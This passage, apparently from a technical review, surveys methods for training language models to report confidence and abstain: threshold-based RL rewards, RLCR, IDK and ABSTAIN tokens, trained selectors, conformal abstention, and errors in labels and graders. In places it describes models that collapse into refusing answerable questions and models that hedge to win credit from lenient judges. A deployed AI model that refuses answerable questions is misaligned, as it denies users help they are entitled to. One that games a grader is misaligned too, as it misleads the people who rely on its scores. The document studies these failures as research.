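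*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific cause and a remedy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which erases the size of the penalty in any group of responses with just two kinds of outcome, not only when answers are rare. Most groups had only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model received little information about what the stated threshold meant.

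Removing the division can let questions with high thresholds dominate training, because a threshold of 0.99 implies a penalty of 99 points. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all three rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. They raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training, so that the penalties were distinct across thresholds early on and less disruptive later. The model didn't learn to tell the thresholds apart when b was fixed at 1, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0.

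The remedy worked on Qwen3-4B. Across eight tests, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% as the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% required at the highest threshold.

He and colleagues compared this method with RLCR, using a program to apply the thresholds to RLCR's stated confidence. The table shows the payoff per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Abstaining on every question would score 0.

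| Model | Training | All eight tests | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 16.7 | −17.3 | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 23.5 | −0.4 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Threshold in the question | 21.4 | −4.8 | −10.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Correctness only | 19.5 | −19.8 | −30.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | RLCR | 23.6 | −17.3 | −31.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Threshold in the question | 26.1 | −1.5 | −13.2 |

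RLCR did better overall with the smaller model, and stating the threshold did better with the larger one. At equal coverage, the two 30B versions had similar error rates, so they were about equally good at ranking their answers. Their payoffs differed mainly because they answered different numbers of questions at a given threshold. A developer with some graded answers could correct part of that difference by rescaling RLCR's confidence.

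Training stated confidence is therefore no longer the only way to get one model that serves many thresholds, but it still lets a developer inspect and rescale the confidence number after training. Stating the threshold in the question requires no program to interpret the response and suits tests with open rubrics. The comparison comes from a single preprint by the developers of one of the two methods, so a small difference in their results shouldn't decide the choice.

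### Is the confidence more than a habit of speech?

A model could learn to write cautious sentences and a moderate percentage without examining its answer. This is a reasonable worry because Kumaran found that, without training to report confidence, a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will abstain better than it predicts whether its answer is correct. RLCR's results on HotpotQA give the worry some support, since reporting 62% for every answer would have done nearly as well.

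In the mathematics run, Damani and colleagues found that the model's analyses of its uncertainty were generic and often unconnected to particular steps. They then trained the base model to imitate 500 analyses that were more specific, written by DeepSeek-R1, before reinforcement learning. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other kinds of question fell from 51% to 44%, perhaps because the imitation stage erased some of what the model had learned.

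Most of RLCR's calibration benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, leaving out the analysis raised RLCR's calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Adding an analysis to a model trained only on correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On BeyondAIME, the AUROC rose from 0.79 with ordinary training to 0.90. General caution can't explain this, because lowering every stated confidence equally wouldn't raise the AUROC. The stated confidence must have depended on something in the response or the problem that indicated which answers were doubtful, though this may partly have been how hard the problem looked.

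Another way to test stated confidence is to ask a model for several answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. For a model trained with RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar kinds of question, so it could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

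### Too few values

He et al. found that their RLCR model only reported confidences that were multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number of decimal places. Confidence thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 therefore have the same effect.

Rounding stated confidence to the nearest 10% hardly matters for most purposes, because it changes the figure by at most 5 percentage points and adds no more than 0.0025 to the expected squared error. It can be a serious problem at very high thresholds. For example, if the model rounds 96% up to 100%, a system with a threshold of 0.99 will show an answer that it should withhold.

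A model may also avoid the top of the confidence scale. In He and colleagues' comparison, the 4B RLCR model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of exactly 0.090 on four tests. One was GSM8K, where it got 93% of the questions right and so should have met every target up to 0.9. The shortfall makes sense if the model never reported confidence of 90% or more and the measure counted giving no answers at the 0.9 threshold as 0% accuracy. If so, the model was too cautious rather than overconfident, and a program that required 90% confidence would have withheld every answer on an easy test.

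Averaging several stated confidences would give finer values. Damani and colleagues had the model analyse the same answer repeatedly and averaged the confidences, which improved the Brier score slightly. But each extra analysis takes computation, and averaging won't help if the model never uses the top of the scale.

### New kinds of question

Trained confidence is least reliable on questions unlike those in training. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets. That average was less than half the error of ordinary training, but still large enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a confidence threshold.

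Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on the factual questions of SimpleQA and described its confidence as a skill that transfers. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They note that this error is similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Gemini answered 55% of the questions correctly and the small model only 6%. With so few correct answers, an error of 0.46 means that the small model still reported roughly 50% confidence on average. With a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%, it would score −40 per 100 questions, compared with −80 before training. The critic's prediction, the best calibrated score on BeyondAIME, had an error of 0.67 on SimpleQA.

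He and colleagues found that larger models can have this problem too. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the test, RLCR training left the 30B model's payoff at −31, no better than training on correctness alone. Stating the threshold in the question raised the payoff to −13, but the model would still have done better by abstaining on every question.

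## Does abstention need a separate component?

Even when a model is trained to state its confidence, a small program must still compare that figure with a threshold to determine whether to abstain. Other researchers add a component specifically for abstaining. It can be a new output token meaning "I don't know", or a selector, a separate scorer that evaluates a finished answer to determine whether to show it.

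### A token for ignorance

In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen, Dobler and colleagues added an IDK token to the vocabulary of existing base models and then continued pretraining them on ordinary text. The text already contains the correct next token, so the method can identify wrong predictions without questions or graded answers.

Ordinary pretraining pulls the model towards giving all its probability to the token that actually comes next. When the model's top prediction is wrong, the new loss moves part of this target to IDK:

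share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the top token)

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and for the last word the model assigns 60% to "Germany" and 15% to "France". The share of the target probability that goes to IDK is ½ × (1 − 15/60), or 37.5%, so training moves the model towards 62.5% for "France" and 37.5% for IDK. When the model's top prediction is right, the share is 0, and an extra penalty lowers the probability of IDK.

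Because of the factor of ½, IDK never gets more of the target than the correct token does. It can still become the model's top prediction, because the correct token varies from passage to passage while IDK gets a share whenever the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose that in some context one token has a 20% chance of coming next, sixteen others have 5% each, and the model's probabilities match. IDK's average share at the start of training is then 16 × 0.05 × 0.375, or 30%, which is more than any other token has.

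However, the share measures how strongly the model favoured a wrong token over the correct one, which is not quite the same as how uncertain it was. If the model gives twenty tokens equal probability, the correct one ties with the top one, so the share is 0 and the loss gives no push towards IDK, even though the probabilities don't distinguish the correct token from the other nineteen.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on about a billion tokens in this way. They tested it on factual questions that GPT-4 had rewritten as sentences to complete. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from their published precision and recall.

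| Method | TriviaQA: right / wrong / withheld | Score, L = 1 | PopQA: right / wrong / withheld | Score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 / 48 / 0 | 4 | 36 / 64 / 0 | −29 |
| Cut-off on the first token's probability | 41 / 17 / 42 | 24 | 21 / 11 / 68 | 9 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 48 / 33 / 19 | 14 | 29 / 43 / 28 | −14 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 52 / 24 / 23 | 28 | 20 / 9 / 70 | 11 |
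| IDK token | 52 / 20 / 28 | 32 | 20 / 6 / 74 | 15 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed 28 wrong answers with no net loss of right ones. On PopQA, it removed about 59 wrong answers and 15 right ones. Measuring agreement among sampled answers worked nearly as well, but it requires several answers to every question. Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss left accuracy almost unchanged, so the extra text can't explain the gain.

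The method needs both the factor of ½ and the extra penalty. Without them, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere, much like the models that collapsed under a three-way reward. Even with both, the two smallest models in the study (70 and 160 million parameters) lost much of their ability to predict text. Their starting probability for IDK was so small that the computer rounded it to 0, which made the loss enormous.

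Much ordinary text is also unpredictable for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Many words could follow "She opened the", and the loss treats a wrong guess there as ignorance too. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to names and similar factual words.

### Training a token on garbled input

Kanber (2025) proposed a simpler method in *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The method garbles copies of a fraction of the training inputs, for instance by shuffling their tokens, and uses the ordinary loss to train the model to output a new ABSTAIN token for those copies.

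Kanber first tried it on a very small network that maps one input token to one output token. In each pass through the training data, the network trained on 20 pairs a hundred times each and another 20 once each. Kanber kept a further 20 pairs for the test.

| Pairs | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Seen 100 times | 100% right | 100% right |
| Seen once | 100% right | 55% right, 45% abstained |
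| Never seen | 95% confidently wrong | 100% abstained |

The bottom row is the headline result. But in the row above it, the network declined nine pairs that the original network got right, so each of these abstentions lost a point whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Kanber is therefore wrong to call this "appropriate uncertainty" and to describe the calibration as perfect. Over all 60 pairs, the token removes 20 wrong answers and 9 right ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.45 points.

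The way Kanber garbled the inputs may explain much of this pattern. He shifted the input token by a random amount, and the vocabulary had only 100 tokens, so a garbled input was probably another token from that vocabulary. Garbling 20% of about 2,000 examples produces about 400 inputs labelled ABSTAIN, or four per token if they were spread evenly. Many of the "never seen" tokens would then have appeared in training with the label ABSTAIN. These labels could also weaken what the network learned from a pair seen once, but would have much less effect on a pair seen a hundred times. This can't be the whole explanation, because abstention on the pairs seen once stayed between 40% and 50% when Kanber varied the garbled share from 5% to 30%.

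He then trained a small language model, a distilled version of BERT, on the SQuAD set of questions about supplied passages. This time he garbled some of the passages. The column of wrong answers below is calculated on the assumption that accuracy is a share of all normal questions, as in the first experiment.

| Garbled share | Normal questions: right | Normal questions: abstained | Normal questions: wrong | Nonsense questions: abstained |
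|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.8% | 0.3% | 41.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 2.3% | 41.7% | 55.5% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 55.2% | 8.5% | 36.3% | 94.5% |

With 10% of the passages garbled, the model declined 89% of the nonsense questions, but it still answered about 42% of normal questions wrongly, the same share as before. It also abstained on about three in every 100 normal questions, and the net effect was to lose about that many right answers. With 20% garbled, wrong answers fell somewhat, but most of that drop disappears if Kanber excluded abstentions when he calculated accuracy.

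The model had learned to recognise garbled text. Nobody can answer a question about a shuffled passage, so the ABSTAIN label doesn't depend on what this particular model knows. When a model gets the meaning of PGGB wrong, the question is well formed, so recognising garbled text wouldn't help it abstain. Cohen and colleagues' loss is better in this respect because it moves probability to the abstention token only when the model itself has made a mistake.

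### Is the missing token the cause?

Kanber argues that hallucination is mainly an architectural problem, because a model must always choose a token from a fixed vocabulary and no token means "I abstain". This is true of his small network, but a chatbot can write "I don't know" with the tokens it already has.

Earlier experiments changed how often models abstained without changing their vocabulary. Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, and Qwen2.5-7B either stopped abstaining or abstained on most questions, depending on the reward. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when instructed that only right answers counted. Both models were able to abstain throughout, and the reward or the instructions determined how often they did.

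A dedicated token also doesn't ensure good decisions. The models that collapsed in Che and colleagues' experiments had a refusal token, and they used it even on questions they could answer. Some of Cohen and colleagues' models didn't need the new token to abstain. In a hand check of 200 outputs in which the trained Mistral model didn't give the right answer, 16% contained words like "unknown" or "mystery".

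A dedicated abstention token makes abstention easier to measure and adjust. Ignorance can be expressed in many ways in ordinary text, and a program has to recognise them all, whereas a single token has one probability that a developer can read and compare with a cut-off. However, the model still has to learn when to use the token.

### A trained selector

A selector leaves the answering model unchanged. Terven and colleagues built one for Qwen3-14B, with extended reasoning switched off, and compared it with a less compute-intensive filter and with reinforcement learning.

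The model gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a program marked an answer correct if it matched a reference. Terven and colleagues used these 8,000 graded answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. The selector is therefore the same 14-billion-parameter model, run a second time with different extra weights. The simpler filter, the calibrated P(True) score, uses the original model's true-or-false judgement without the adapter. Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector's output and compared it with t in the same way.

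The table gives results for 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over two thresholds, t = 0.65 and t = 0.85. Results for trained systems are also averaged over three training runs. The payoff is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
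| Filter before calibration | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 |
| Abstain on everything | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and had a lower error rate. The gain of 1.8 points appeared in all three runs, with a 99% interval of 1.0 to 2.6.

These averages combine two improvements. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector reduced the share of wrong answers from 23% to 16%. At 0.85, the filter answered two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered about 21% and got 11% of those wrong. Nearly all of the extra coverage therefore comes from the higher threshold.

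The 8,000 graded answers alone were not enough. The payoff stayed at 2.4 when Terven and colleagues used them only to rescale the original judgement. The adapter helped because it could learn new signs that an answer was wrong, which raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. Some of those signs may be specific to TriviaQA, because the selector scored below 0 on a second dataset.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also found that a scorer trained on graded answers beat untrained signals. Their scorer uses measurements of how much the layers thought to store facts change the model's activations. With Gemma-3-4B, it had a higher AUROC than eight other methods on all six of their datasets. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions:

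| Signal | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 |
| P(True) | 0.70 |
| Trained scorer | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy, which misses myths that a model repeats, did slightly worse than chance here. The trained scorer had the advantage of learning from graded examples of such mistakes.

### Twelve inconclusive runs

Terven and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-14B to make the decision itself. The question stated a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, and the reward was the payoff at that threshold. They compared four versions of the training, with three runs of each:

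| Responses compared together | Thresholds per question | Threshold in the reward | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One | As stated | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 |
| 8 | One | As stated | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 |
| 8 | All three | As stated | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 |
| 8 | All three | Always 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 |

All four versions made the model far more cautious than it was with a prompt alone. But the differences between them varied too much from run to run to show which choices help. For example, making the reward follow the stated threshold changed the payoff by +5.1, +7.5 and −1.9 points in the three pairs of runs. The 99% interval for the average change is −2.2 to 8.4 points.

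The threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 points in the third version and 2.2 points in the fourth. The fourth version's reward never depended on the stated threshold, so even the third version's small drop may have come from the prompt rather than the reward.

The way training compares responses suggests one reason. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. If all eight responses are answers, every reward contains the same −t, and the subtraction removes it. With five right answers and three wrong ones:

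advantage of a right answer = (1 − t) − (4/7 − t) = 3/7

advantage of a wrong answer = −t − (5/7 − t) = −5/7

Neither figure depends on t, so the model learns from this group exactly what it would learn from plain accuracy. If an abstention replaces one of the wrong answers, its advantage is 0 − (5/7 − t), or about t − 0.71, which is negative at a threshold of 0.65 and positive at 0.85. The model can learn when the threshold makes abstaining worthwhile only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

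This differs from the problem He and colleagues found, where dividing by the standard deviation erased the penalty. Terven and colleagues had turned that division off, and subtraction alone removed the threshold. Groups containing only answers were probably common early in training, since the original model answered 79% of the test questions even with a threshold in its prompt. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains the variation between runs.

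Reinforcement learning showed no reliable advantage over the selector, but the comparison was uneven. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions, because a timing check had led the researchers to halve the planned number, while the selector learned from 2,000. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs also took longer, at about two hours each, compared with about 38 minutes for each of the three selector runs. A larger budget or a better grader might have changed the result. Reinforcement learning did help in an earlier round with the same model, where a reward that followed the threshold beat a reward only for right answers by about 17 points per 100 questions.

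### A limit on the error rate

Neither the filter nor the selector guarantees any particular error rate. Conformal abstention does, under one important assumption. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, describe a version that works with an unmodified model:

- The model gives one main answer and ten more at random.
- The model then counts how many of the ten match the main answer, which gives a confidence score.
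- The developer runs this on a calibration set, a collection of n questions with known answers.
- The developer chooses the lowest cut-off for which (wrong answers shown + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than a chosen limit, α.

With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the cut-off must allow no more than 9 wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The added 1 is for the next question, which the system might also get wrong, so at worst it gets 10 of the 200 wrong. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance that the system gets it wrong is at most 5%.

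The guarantee limits the expected share of all questions answered wrongly to at most α. It holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score leads to more abstention. In one test, Gemini Pro answered reasoning questions that often called for long replies, with α set to 10%. The system abstained on about 12% of questions when it measured confidence by counting matching answers, and on 22% when it used the probability of the answer's text, with a similar error rate. Small calibration sets also increase abstention. With only 15 calibration questions, the system abstained on about half of questions even when counting matching answers.

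This score can't detect mistakes that the model repeats confidently, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge, but those mistakes still count as errors in the calibration set. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time on 6% of questions, raising the cut-off can't bring the system within a 5% error limit, so it has to abstain on everything.

The limit also applies to all questions, including those the system declines. In the worked example, answering the 50 easier questions produces 5 errors per 100 questions and a selective risk of 10%. Another system might answer only 10 questions and get 5 wrong. It satisfies the same 5% limit even though half of its answers are false. Users see only the answers, so Xu and colleagues argue that a guarantee should concern the share of those that are right. Theirs starts from this relation:

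accuracy of the answers shown = (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / coverage

For the worked example, this is (45/55 × 0.55)/0.5, or 90%. The developer chooses the coverage, and the method calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a calibration set. One step in that calculation treats the model's accuracy on the set as its true accuracy. With a few hundred questions, the true accuracy could be several points lower, so the bound is less firm than the usual conformal guarantee.

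### When the calibration set stops being representative

Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning the new question could have appeared anywhere in the calibration set without changing the probabilities. If a developer calibrates on trivia but users ask about tax law, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

The assumption can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights in eight small models, which a company might change to save memory or adjust its service. They studied prediction sets, lists of candidate answers that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, at one low-precision setting, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when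 they had been calibrated at that same setting. When they had been calibrated at other settings, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

A cut-off on a confidence score can have the same problem, although Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test abstention. For example, a higher temperature makes a model's answers vary more, so fewer of them match, even for facts it knows. One of their remedies is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most cautious cut-off. An abstaining system that did this would answer fewer questions.

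### Component or retraining?

Abstention does not need a separate component, since several models have learned to abstain without one. Whether a developer should add one depends first on how much compute it requires. A selector takes little compute to train but has to run after every answer. Conformal abstention, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe it, needs ten further answers and a comparison. A retrained model needs no extra compute when people use it, and an abstention is usually shorter than the answer it replaces. For a service with many users, the compute saved could soon exceed the compute used for training.

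A separate component is easier to adjust. Terven and colleagues compared the systems on the same 200 TriviaQA questions at several thresholds. Each cell gives coverage, then selective risk, and the last column shows the best of their four reinforcement-learning versions.

| Threshold | Calibrated filter | Trained selector | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 47% / 23% | 46% / 16% | 30% / 27% |
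| 0.75 | 24% / 17% | 34% / 11% | 30% / 28% |
| 0.85 | 0.5% / 0% | 19% / 7% | 29% / 27% |
| 0.95 | 0% / undefined | 1% / 0% | 25% / 25% |

The selector became steadily more careful as the threshold rose. The retrained model hardly changed, and at a threshold of 0.95 a quarter of its answers were still wrong. He and colleagues got a much stronger response by changing how training handled the penalty, so the weak response is a flaw in the particular training recipe. But a developer can change a selector's threshold without retraining, and can remove the selector if it works badly.

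Developers who use another company's model usually can't change its weights, and then they need a separate component for abstention. Terven and colleagues' selector takes only the question and the answer as input, so in principle these developers could train one. They couldn't use Xu and colleagues' scorer, because it needs the model's activations.

Excessive refusal is also easier to undo with a selector than with a retrained model. A retrained model can collapse into refusing everything, and the developer then has to go back to an earlier version. If a selector blocks almost everything, as the filter did at 0.85, lowering the threshold brings the answers back. Retraining can also affect other abilities. In the hand check of Mistral's outputs, 9% of the failures were on questions that the original model had answered correctly. Xu and colleagues argue that training a model to admit ignorance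 tends to generalise poorly and make the model too cautious, but they don't test this because their experiments include no retrained model.

A selector can withhold a wrong answer but can't correct it. Retraining can also improve the answers themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, given web pages to read, gave more right answers after training with a three-way reward. A selector that accepts or rejects whole replies is also poorly suited to long ones. If one date in a biography is uncertain, a model that has learned to handle doubt could leave it out, but the selector would have to show a date that may be wrong or withhold the entire text.

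A developer could use both methods by training the answering model first and then fitting a selector to its answers. Terven and colleagues ran their selector only on answers from the original model, so it is not known whether a selector would add to the benefit of training.

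## Where do the training labels come from, and does the skill carry over?

Question datasets, such as trivia sets, come with the right answers, but they don't record which questions a particular model can answer, because that differs between models. A developer therefore has to test the model on each question, grade its answers, and turn the grades into training labels or rewards. Mistakes at any of these steps affect which questions the model learns to abstain on.

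### Working out what a model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early method in *R-Tuning*. They ran a model once over its training questions and compared each answer with the reference. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't, and trained the model on the result. In one variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the correct answer for the questions the model got wrong.

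Another variant chooses the labels without using the reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". This version ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original did in 8 of 12 comparisons. But it can't detect errors that the model repeats, and it labels half the questions "unsure" even if the model answers nearly all of them correctly.

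A single answer is a noisy guide to what a model knows. In the worked example, if the developer samples one answer to each question, about 5 of the 50 easier questions will look unknown and about 10 of the 50 harder ones will look known. This noise does little harm if the model is learning to state a probability, because about 90% of the labels for the easier questions and 20% for the harder ones will still be "known". It matters more if the developer wants a reliable yes-or-no label for each question.

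Many later methods therefore sample several answers. *TIAR* (2026) describes a common rule that labels a question "I don't know" only if none of the samples is right. This makes the labels more stable but changes their meaning, because a single right sample is enough for a question to count as known. The table shows the chance that a question counts as known.

| Probability of a right answer | One sample | Any of 16 right | Any of 256 right |
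|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 97% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 16 samples, about 49 of the 50 harder questions in the worked example count as known. A model that learned these labels would answer almost everything and, with a penalty of 3, score close to −80. The share of right samples has to be compared with the threshold t, just as p does. Here t is 0.75, so if the developer required at least 12 of the 16 samples to be right, the labels would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

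Reinforcement learning doesn't need a label for each question, because a grader marks the current model's answers throughout training.

### Labels that go out of date

A label made before training describes the model as it was then. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured how quickly such labels can become outdated. They briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then retested it on the whole set.

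On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the model initially gave the right option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions. After the brief training, that probability rose on up to 69% of them. On TriviaQA, the measure was the share of right answers among ten samples, and it rose on only 12% to 23% of the questions that started below 50%. These figures include small improvements, such as a rise from 20% to 21%, so they overstate how many questions the model learned to answer.

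If the training target is still "I don't know" for a question the model now answers correctly, the model learns to withhold that answer. It may also start to refuse similar questions. The original R-Tuning format could make this worse, since it trains the model on the correct answer while also training it to be unsure of that answer.

Zhu and colleagues blame outdated labels for part of the excessive refusal that other researchers saw. In an earlier study they cite, training on such labels cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. To fix this, they drop any "I don't know" example on which the model improved during the brief training. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions.

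| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know", no training | 50 / 17 / 33 | 54 / 21 / 25 |
| Labels from the initial model | 64 / 22 / 15 | 45 / 13 / 41 |
| The same, without questions that improved | 62 / 18 / 20 | 43 / 11 / 46 |

After the filter removed outdated labels, the model gave about two fewer right answers per 100 questions on both tests. It should have given more if those labels were the main cause of needless refusals. Wrong answers fell too, so with a penalty of 3 the score rose from −1 to 7 on MMLU and from 6 to 9 on TriviaQA. The filter was useful, but it made the model more cautious. The evidence that labels go out of date is stronger than the evidence that they cause much of the excessive refusal.

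Reinforcement learning usually keeps changing a model for longer. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both with and without its tools fell substantially between the first 40 steps of a run and steps 201 to 240. A list of unknown questions made at the start would therefore have been partly wrong by the end.

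Some recent methods make new labels during training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of responses to each question from the current model. If any response is right, right answers earn 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1. *REIN* (2026) uses a similar rule with 16 responses, and notes that the result depends on the current model, the number of samples and how the model generates them.

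These labels stay up to date, but they still treat a question as known after a single success. Suppose k responses in a group are answers and the rest are abstentions. With KARL's rewards measured from the group's mean, and leaving aside any division by the standard deviation, the average push towards answering is proportional to:

p − (1 − p)ᵏ

The second term is the chance that all k answers are wrong. If the model answers in 15 of 16 responses, training favours answering whenever p is above about 13%. If it answers in only one, p has to exceed 50%. The threshold is therefore set by how often the model answers, rather than by the developer.

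KARL nevertheless did well in practice. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions that people typed into Google. They first mixed KARL's reward with a plain accuracy reward to keep the model from refusing too much early on, then used KARL's reward alone. The final model answered 43% of NQ test questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 35% and 12% for the fixed three-way reward used in TruthRL. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, KARL scores 26 and the three-way reward 23. With a penalty of 3, the three-way reward scores higher, at about 0 to KARL's −7, as expected given KARL's low built-in threshold. On three other tests, though, KARL roughly matched or beat the three-way reward even with a penalty of 3.

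### When the grader is wrong

Fresh answers are useful only if they are graded correctly. Terven and colleagues used exact matching, which marks an answer right if it matches one of the listed references after a program standardises the text. This method marks correct answers wrong when they take a form that isn't on the list.

The audit covered 150 responses, half from TriviaQA and half from NQ-Open, a version of NQ without supporting documents. ChatGPT proposed a grade for each response, and one person reviewed them all. The reviewer confirmed all 64 responses that exact matching had marked right and also accepted 40 that it had marked wrong. Only 19 of the responses marked wrong were clearly wrong, and three were unclear.

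These numbers don't give the grader's error rate, because Terven and colleagues chose fixed numbers of responses from different categories, regardless of how common each kind is in the full tests. The reviewer could also see the proposed grades and the references. But in every clear mistake, exact matching rejected a right answer, and mistakes like that change what a model learns about its own knowledge.

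Suppose a grader rejects a fifth of all right answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model with a 90% chance of being right will receive credit only 72% of the time, so a strictly proper scoring rule will teach it to report 72%. On the harder questions, it will learn to report 16% instead of 20%. Both reports are below the threshold of 0.75 that goes with a penalty of 3, so the model will abstain on all 100 questions and score 0, when it could have scored 30.

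More generally, if the grader rejects a share f of right answers, the model should answer only when:

p(1 − f) > t, or p > t/(1 − f)

If the grader marks 20% of correct answers wrong (f = 0.2), a threshold of 0.75 effectively becomes 0.94. A penalty of 9 for wrong answers normally sets the threshold at 0.9, but with this grader the required probability would be 1.125, so answering would never be worthwhile. A developer who measures calibration with the same grader won't notice the problem, because the grader will mark 72% of the answers given at 72% confidence as right, when 90% of them are actually correct.

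The same arithmetic applies to the run in which Wei and colleagues replaced their grader with a simple program and the Llama model stopped giving right answers. When that model had web pages to read and answered every question, it got 60% right. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, answering would have lost points on average if the grader rejected more than a sixth of those right answers.

The grader may also reject correct answers more often for some kinds of question than for others. A date has few acceptable forms, but a person's name can include a middle initial, a title or a different spelling. If the grader rejects no correct dates and 30% of correct names, a model that is right 90% of the time on both will learn to report 90% confidence for dates and 63% for names. Raising all its confidence scores by one formula can't correct this, because the model now ranks names below dates even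 though it is equally likely to be right about both.

Language models used as judges can recognise different wordings of an answer, but they make other mistakes. Terven and colleagues tested one on 56 specially written cases. It gave the expected grade on 44 (79%), short of their 90% requirement, so they didn't use it.

Che and colleagues raise another problem with such judges, which is that they may give credit for hedging. A model might write "probably Lyon, though some sources give Paris", and a lenient judge might accept this when the right answer is Paris. If a judge credits hedged text at some rate, they point out, a proper scoring rule becomes less accurate in proportion to that rate. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of being right and the judge also accepts a quarter of its wrong answers because they are hedged, the model gets the best expected score by reporting 0.2 + 0.8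 × 0.25, or 40%. Che and colleagues therefore limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. The extra credit from a lenient judge also raises the correctness part of the reward, so the model gains by hedging even when a plain answer would be more useful.

### From one set of questions to another

A model could fit its labels perfectly and still learn something that holds only for the training questions. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on TriviaQA, then ran it unchanged on 500 NQ-Open questions. Its payoff averaged −0.012 per question across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which was better than the calibrated filter's −0.031 but worse than the 0 from abstaining on every question.

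The selector's ability to rank answers mostly carried over. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.79 on NQ-Open, where the filter's was 0.65. Its probabilities were less reliable. At a threshold of 0.65, it showed 15% of the answers, and only 54% of those were right. At 0.85, it showed 4%, and 66% of those were right. The formula that converted its scores into probabilities came from TriviaQA, where an answer with the same score was more likely to be right.

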